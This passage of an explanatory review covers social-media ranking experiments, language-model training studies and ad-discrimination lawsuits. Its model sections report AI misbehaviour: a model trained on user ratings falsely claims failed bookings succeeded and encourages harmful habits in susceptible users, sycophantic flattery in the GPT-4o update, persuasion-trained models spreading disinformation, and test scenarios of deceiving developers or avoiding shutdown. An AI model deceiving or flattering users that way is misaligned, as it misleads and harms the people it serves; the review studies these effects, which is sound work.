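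An algorithm that has influenced whom someone follows also influences that person's chronological feed. This small feedback loop within one person's account complicates the comparison between an algorithm and a user's own choices. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison ignores this influence, so they may have underestimated the algorithm's long-term effect.

One weakness of this explanation is that users had originally chosen their own feeds. People who seek out a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than those who accept the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences and still found the asymmetry, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Most of the change in views also seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents.

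The experiment also cannot show that X's engagement objective caused the conservative tilt. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average, so the system clearly favored popular material, and conservative posts may have been more engaging at the time. But a rule that directly favored conservative posts would have had the same result. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months when the experiment ran, though Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016.

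### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of certain political posts. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile.

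The study ran in July and August 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Before the changes, hostile posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

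Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, those shown fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than people with unaltered feeds, and those shown more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the American parties. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it could be anything from negligible to nearly twice the estimate.

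In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported being about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported being about 5 points angrier. These differences no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

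The results show that hostile posts can make people dislike the other party, and that a ranking rule can reduce the effect. Whether an engagement objective puts those posts in the feed is a separate question. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. On that evidence, maximizing engagement would show people more political posts, including hostile ones. Moving hostile posts within the feed had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, though the study was too small to rule out modest changes.

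*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment that tested five ranking rules on Facebook, X and Reddit. The organizers invited researchers to propose feeds that might improve relations between political groups. Judges chose three, and the organizers added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied them to the feeds of randomly chosen participants, while others kept their ordinary feeds. The study included 9,386 people.

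| Change to the feed | Effect on polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Move up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Do the same, and also move down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
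| Add news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five feeds, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, because they felt both warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. This effect is probably smaller than the 2.1 degrees Piccardi and colleagues found, which counted only feelings toward the other party.

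Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and with that many tests a single false positive would not be surprising. The result is more convincing because all five feeds changed polarization in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect. Empathy, well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change significantly.

The effect on engagement differed between platforms. Daily time on the site fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Protecting users' preferences reduced engagement in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, but the increase on X suggests that a real platform may not be maximizing time on the site well enough for every change to reduce it.

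People's reported experiences on social media got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The added news and the posts that defied stereotypes caused most of the decline. The feed that moved down insults and outrage reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five. Adding news reduced polarization just as much, but people liked that feed less, so a platform that ranked by stated preferences might reject it.

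Both browser-extension studies reordered posts after the platform had selected them and, at least at first, did not affect the platform's data or predictions. During the longer study, which ran for six months, the platforms would also have learned from what people clicked in the altered feeds, so its results probably include some feedback-loop effects.

### YouTube's recommendations and viewers' choices

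Journalists and researchers have often suggested that YouTube's recommendations draw viewers toward political extremes. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), using automated accounts that copied real people's viewing. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. About three quarters came from people who watched at least some far-right news, though such people accounted for only about 1% of the available histories.

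For each person's viewing history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. The first bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The second always clicked the top recommendation beside the current video, the third picked at random from the top 30 recommendations beside it, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that followed the real person. The difference was small for viewers of centrist news, but for viewers of far-right news it grew with the number of far-right videos in their history. The researchers estimated that a person whose first 60 videos were all far-right would go on to score about 0.2 points higher than a bot that always took the top recommendation, on a scale where zero is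 non-partisan.

In a second experiment, bots that had been watching far-right news switched to moderate news. Within about 30 videos of the switch, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar recommendations, whether the bots had previously watched 30 or 120 videos. Far-right videos stayed on the homepage longer, especially for bots with a long history.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. They limit this conclusion to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Other studies that Milli and colleagues cite support the emphasis on choice because they found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites.

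But real viewers don't click at random. If three of the 30 recommendations beside a video are far-right, a bot choosing at random picks one of them 10% of the time, while an enthusiast can pick one every time. The method attributes the difference to the viewer's preference, even though the recommender supplied the videos. The real person's history also includes videos that YouTube recommended earlier, so the measured preference may partly result from past recommendations.

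### Why the findings seem to conflict

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. A viewer might pick far-right videos 80% of the time when choosing for himself, while the recommender would show him 50% and the channels he subscribes to would show him 30%. The recommender then makes his viewing less extreme than his own picks would, but more extreme than his subscriptions would. Hosseinmardi and colleagues made the first kind of comparison on YouTube, and Milli and colleagues made the second kind on Twitter, so both results can be correct.

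The studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading each tweet, while Guess and colleagues asked about political attitudes over weeks and months. Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on hostility between the parties, but Gauthier and colleagues did find a change in opinions on current events. If a feed moves everyone's opinions to the right by the same amount, the gap between the parties stays the same, so a study that measures only the gap would miss the shift.

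An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is also so close to zero that one team might detect it and another might not, even if the underlying effect were the same. The experiments that found changes in hostility between the parties also targeted political content directly, whereas a chronological feed removes some divisive posts and adds others.

Most of the experiments were short compared with the years people had already spent on these platforms. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect within a week but did not test whether it lasted. Stray and colleagues found a broadly similar effect after several months. They think six months is probably long enough for people to adjust to a new ranking, based on industry experience that this takes about three months. Neither result shows what would happen to someone who had never used an algorithmic feed.

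All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users and left the rest of the network the same. A person with a chronological feed still sees what friends post and share, and those friends found much of it through an algorithm. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people also gives politicians and publishers no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits from changing everyone's feed, because writers would then have more reason to be constructive. That is plausible, but no experiment described here tested it. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network, removing popularity ranking for everyone did not reduce political segregation.

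### When Facebook changed its objective for everyone

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions". The change applied to all users.

Facebook explained in a post called *Bringing People Closer Together* that its ranking would now predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends, and would favor posts that started conversations in the comments. Posts from publishers and businesses would get less space. Facebook justified the change with research suggesting that contact with friends and family is good for people, while passively reading and watching may not be. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

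By this account, the company had recognized that time and clicks were poor proxies for what users valued, and had chosen meaningful conversation as a better goal. But it still had to measure that goal with proxies such as comments and shares, and a family argument about immigration can produce many of both.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, using internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties turning toward outrage because the new ranking rewarded it. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. That is surely right, but the change could still have made them worse.

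If the internal research was correct, the people writing posts also changed their behavior in response to the new objective, an effect that an experiment on a few thousand users would miss. The size of the effect is harder to establish. Comparing Facebook before and after January 2018 would mix the effects of the new objective with those of everything else that happened in politics and on the platform. To test both users and writers, a platform would have to change the objective for some whole communities and not others, so that people, their friends and the local pages they follow all switched together.

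## Language models trained with different rewards or different data

Outside researchers can't retrain Facebook's ranking system, but they can train a small language model several times and change one thing each time. Some experiments change the reward, some change the training text, and a few change both.

Developers build a chatbot in stages. *Pretraining* teaches a base model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it to imitate examples of good answers. In *preference training*, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. RLHF does this with a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The comparisons are training data,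 but they also set the objective, so it can be hard to tell whether the data or the objective caused a failure at this stage.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

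OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding *sycophancy* in check. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.)

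A made-up example shows how adding user approval to the reward can favor flattery over honesty. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total reward, the honest answer wins 0.74 to 0.66. If approval's share rises to two fifths and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.68.

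The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of evidence as the signal OpenAI had just added.

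OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week it withdrew the update, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. That is plausible, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to compare the update with a version that lacked only the new signal.

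### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when user ratings are the whole reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users who rated the conversations, and training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The updated model was used for the next round of conversations.

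In one setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit and gave high ratings if they got it. In another, they asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and only the model could see the error. Users tended to give low ratings when the model reported it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. Gemma 2 models also became much more harmful after the same training.

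Most real people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their worst habits, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from details in the conversation and encourage their bad habits, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. This behavior earns more reward than treating all users the same. If 98 of 100 users reward sensible advice and two reward encouragement, a model that gives everyone sensible advice earns 98 approvals, but a model that can tell the groups apart earns all 100.

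Standard tests may miss harm that affects so few users. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Bad behavior learned in one setting often carried over to others, but even the models trained entirely on susceptible users often showed no change on these tests.

Mixing established safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harm only slightly, less than the researchers expected. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This worked in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model shifted from outright lies to subtler manipulation.

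The susceptible users' ratings accurately recorded their approval, just as the hospital records in Obermeyer and colleagues' study accurately recorded what patients cost. The mistake was in using approval as a proxy for benefit, not in the ratings themselves. Because Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward harm, the study shows the effect of training on such ratings, but not how many real users would give them.

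### Training for sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to have each problem, before and after training with the second method.

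| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

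Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's abstract makes the changes sound larger. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and omits that Llama's rate fell. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in campaign disinformation, but the gain is from Llama and the rise is from Qwen.

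The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time.

It is less clear that competition for the audience caused the dishonesty. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its success in sales barely changed. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the harm could come from further training on a model's own writing, regardless of the audience's opinion. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would test this.

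### Tests that reward guessing

User approval and sales are imperfect measures of a good answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even counting correct answers, which looks safer, encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

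Their argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining and assumes that every statement in the training text is true. To produce only true statements, a model would in effect have to be able to tell true statements from plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in telling true statements from false ones.

The exact version subtracts two terms, which are small when false possibilities greatly outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

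These errors can occur without bad data, but the amount of data still matters. A model that matched the true distribution of text perfectly would not make them, but matching it would take a prohibitively large amount of text. The pretraining objective contributes because it rewards the model for resembling the text, which is full of specific dates. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never say anything false, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

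The second part of the argument is that the tests developers use to compare and improve finished models usually reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the guess would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the model would do better to say "I don't know".

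Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main tests because they think a few additional tests for hallucination would achieve little while most tests still reward guessing. They show which behavior the scoring favors, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from it. To measure that, developers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the current scoring and one with the proposed scoring.

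### Changing the text and keeping the method

Other experiments keep the training method and change the training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

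The educational version is the more informative comparison because its code was also insecure, but the apparent reason for writing it was different. This suggests that the models learned something about how an assistant behaves as well as how to write code. A developer who checked the dataset only for errors in the code could not have told the harmful version from the harmless one.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the data much earlier in training. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. For the third and fourth, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in the third and well in the fourth.

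They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them *misaligned*, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They wrote the added documents about situations similar to those in one set of scenarios but not the other, to see whether the effect would spread.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
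|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models had the same objective, which was to predict the next word, so they clearly show that data alone can change a model's behavior.

The good stories had a much clearer effect than the bad ones. The bad stories made no difference to the second set of questions. The rise from 45% to 51% could partly mean that the model became less consistent, because a model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time. The questions also measure only which action a model picks in a written scenario, and it may act differently in a real one.

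Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time and the model trained with good stories 9%. The model trained with bad stories also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on a lot of bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove later. If so, a developer can't judge a dataset without knowing what training will follow it.

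### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference training tends to make a model's answers less varied. Xiao and colleagues traced the disappearance of minority preferences to the training formula, but Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety to the people who compare the answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that raters tend to favor the answer that already has a higher probability under the base model, even when both answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would therefore still score conventional answers higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the loss of variety a "data-level phenomenon, not purely algorithmic".

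The two explanations can work together, because the raters' preferences determine the direction of a change and the strength of the training determines its size. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, the starting model tells the more familiar one 60% of the time, and raters prefer the familiar one by 55 to 45. Under the formula in the theory section, training raises the familiar joke's share to 65% with a heavy penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 1), and to 92% with a light one (β = 0.1). If the raters had no preference, the share would stay at 60% under either penalty.

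Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that it can leave a model with too much or too little variety, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

The same question about raters arises with sycophancy. The standard account goes back to Sharma and colleagues (2023). According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), they found sycophancy in five leading assistants across a variety of writing tasks. They also found that, in recorded preferences, people tended to favor answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones, and concluded that these preferences were probably part of the cause.

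In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed three large collections of human comparisons between answers. They used a language model to rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user, then checked whether people had preferred the answer that agreed more.

| Who compared the answers | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
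|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Users of a public website (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak on average, and some of it is harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. But it varies widely. When users made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 among the crowdworkers, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. The three groups of raters saw different conversations and had different instructions, so the gap may not come from the raters. Whatever the cause, a developer who trained on Chatbot Arena would reward a good deal of sycophancy that a developer who trained on Community Alignment would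 not.

### From raters to the finished model

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive mathematically how a preference for agreement passes from the raters to the reward model and then to the chatbot. The formula in the theory section weights each answer according to its reward, so agreement with a false claim becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrections.

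Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. Agreement rises to 27%. Training four times as strongly multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5, and agreement rises to 56%. If the reward favors corrections by the same amount, agreement falls to 14% with the weaker training and 5% with the stronger. Stronger optimization can make a model either more or less sycophantic, depending on the reward.

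To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions.

The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per prompt increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. The researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the sorting did not guarantee this result.

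In this account, sycophancy starts with the raters, the reward model learns it, and optimization increases it. The paper also describes two exceptions. A reward model that can't fit the raters' preferences exactly may not share their bias. And under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections score better on average. In that case, the strength of the training affects whether sycophancy rises or falls, as well as by how much.

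Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model that scores answers according to written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied only these instructions while training copies of Llama 3.2 3B on the same 30,823 prompts. The judge rewarded qualities such as empathy, supportiveness or social harmony, or their opposites. Another language model wrote the instructions from a request that did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony, for instance, rewarded answers that avoided correcting users who were factually wrong.

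After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for these qualities agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for the models rewarded for the opposites. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and was in the same direction for all 20 qualities. So a change in the objective alone can cause sycophancy, though the effect here was small. The researchers picked qualities likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen ones gave mixed results.

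### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training can't fully explain sycophancy, because some researchers have found it in base models, which have had no preference training. Others have found hardly any sycophancy in base models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the two groups measured different behaviors. They used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of five families of open models, from the base model to the public release.

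The first behavior is deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model did this to some extent, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept the same ranking of sources.

It also made models much more certain of their answers, which can hide their deference. Suppose a base model favors the right answer over answer B by 3 to 1, and a user's claim that B is right divides those odds by four. The model switches to B. A finished model that starts at 20 to 1 drops to 5 to 1 after the same claim and keeps its answer. A test that counted only changed answers would rate the finished model as less sycophantic, although the claim influenced both models equally.

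The second behavior is giving way after the user objects. The researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, but every finished model gave way more often than its base model, even on questions where the two had been equally certain. Naming a wrong answer had a stronger effect. The finished models adopted the wrong answer on 12–52% of the questions they could answer when the user suggested it in the original question, and on 61–100% when the user suggested it in a reply.

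This second behavior sometimes began before preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at every stage. Each stage changes both the data and the training method, so these comparisons show when a behavior appears but not which of the two causes it.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers an explanation for both behaviors. A useful model has to take account of what people tell it, and the paper suggests that factual sycophancy is probably a case of giving the user's opinion too much weight. Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues fits this view. They put a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, with no further training. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points, while a profile of someone else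 made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so training probably affects how much weight a model gives to such information.

### Changing both the data and the method

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating the effects of the data from those of the objective. They worked with OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Their test uses 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answers correctly at first. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer.

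About half of OLMo 3's preference data pairs a chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with a rejected answer to the same prompt from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. This is meant to let a model learn from the difference in quality even if neither answer is perfect. But the large model is also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Switches to a wrong answer |
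|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 32% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 35% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% |
| Imitating the chosen answers, with no comparisons | Less than 22% |
| Six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected answers | 32% or more |

Looking through the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and in none of them does the model abandon a correct answer. Chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. Removing 60,000 of the examples identified as most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy, although the method used to identify them had worked for another kind of bad behavior.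 The signal seems to be spread across the whole dataset, in many small differences between the two models' writing.

The model became sycophantic even though the labels in this data did not reward agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the explanation based on raters, in which a model becomes sycophantic because people reward agreement.

The table does not cleanly separate the effect of the data from the effect of the objective. Swapping the labels lowers the rate from 35% to 0.6%, a larger drop than replacing DPO with imitation, which lowers it from 32% to somewhere below 22%. But the swap kept every prompt and answer and changed only which answer the training favored. In a method that learns from comparisons, that label is both part of the data and the target, as cost was in the hospital's records. Replacing DPO with imitation also changes more than the objective,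 because a model that imitates the chosen answers never sees the rejected ones.

Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, which a developer can check before training by testing the models that write the answers. They trained 15 more models on answers from different pairs of large and small models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. Tülu 3's developers took their preference data from a varied pool of models, and DPO made their model slightly less sycophantic, as Yao and colleagues also found. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

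## What courts and regulators have decided about responsibility

If an advertiser offers a job to everyone and the platform shows the ad mostly to men, a court has to decide whether anyone broke the law and, if so, who. Most of the American decisions so far come from an early stage of a lawsuit, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the case can legally continue. A plaintiff who wins at this stage hasn't proved that the platform discriminated. Two European equality bodies, neither of them a court, have gone further and made findings about Facebook's job ads.

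### Section 230

The main legal obstacle to suing an American platform over ads is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on a forum, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum.

The protection doesn't cover content the service helped create. In 2008 a federal appeals court denied immunity to Roommates.com, which made users state the gender, sexual orientation and family status they wanted in a tenant, then used the answers to decide which listings other people could see.

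People who sue over ad delivery argue that choosing who sees an ad is the platform's own conduct, as when a platform shows an advertiser's job ad mostly to men.

### Insurance ads in California

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman who wanted life insurance, sued Facebook in 2020 because she had not received insurance ads that went only to men or younger people. Some insurers had used Facebook's age and gender menus to exclude her. But Liapes also alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when an advertiser had set no such limits.

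In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the California Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal of a discrimination case against Facebook, which had argued that its tools were neutral. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers only intentional discrimination, so showing that a neutral practice affects women more than men isn't enough. The court reasoned that a system that uses age and gender to decide who gets an ad is not neutral, and that evidence of skew can help show intent. Facebook's aim of making ads relevant and earning more from clicks was no excuse, because a business may not discriminate for profit.

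The judges also refused Facebook immunity under Section 230. They reasoned that Facebook was partly responsible for developing the content because it required users to give their age and gender, offered advertisers menus for excluding people, and allegedly used the same characteristics to deliver ads. That reasoning fits the menus better than the delivery algorithm, since an ad has the same words and pictures whoever sees it.

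ICLE (2023), a law and economics center, objected in a letter that some correlation between ad delivery and traits like gender is probably inevitable with so many auctions. It also argued that the ruling came close to making platforms automatically liable for that correlation. The first point is right, because Ali and colleagues produced a gender skew just by changing an ad's budget. But the ruling relied on the allegation that Facebook uses age and gender directly, which would not describe a skew that came only from prices.

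Suing the advertiser instead can fail for a different reason. *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how Shah, a 37-year-old man, sued the advertiser Woodbury, but not Facebook, for targeting users aged 18 to 24. The court dismissed the claim because Shah himself alleged that Facebook would have discriminated against him whatever audience Woodbury chose.

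The court was in effect asking whether the harm would remain if one part were changed. Under this test, everyone can escape responsibility when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If the advertiser and the platform would each have excluded Shah, he still would not have seen the ad if only one of them had been corrected.

### College ads in Washington, D.C.

A case about college ads separates the two roles more clearly. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges in *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users. Imana and colleagues found the same pattern in their education audit.

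On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the Equal Rights Center's case against Meta (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). The Center says Meta and the advertiser choose the target audience together, but Meta alone decides who in that audience gets the ad.

Meta argued that the Equal Rights Center had not properly alleged either intentional discrimination or an unjustified *disparate impact*, which is a practice's unequal effect on a group. A disparate-impact plaintiff must name a specific practice and connect it to the disparity. Williams accepted the use of the delivery algorithm as the practice and did not require the Equal Rights Center to allege which part of the algorithm was at fault.

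The Equal Rights Center also makes a consumer protection claim. Meta tells users that it matches ads to them by relevance and value, and the Center alleges that this is misleading because race also plays a part. Under the relevant D.C. rules, misleading users can be illegal even if the company didn't intend to do so.

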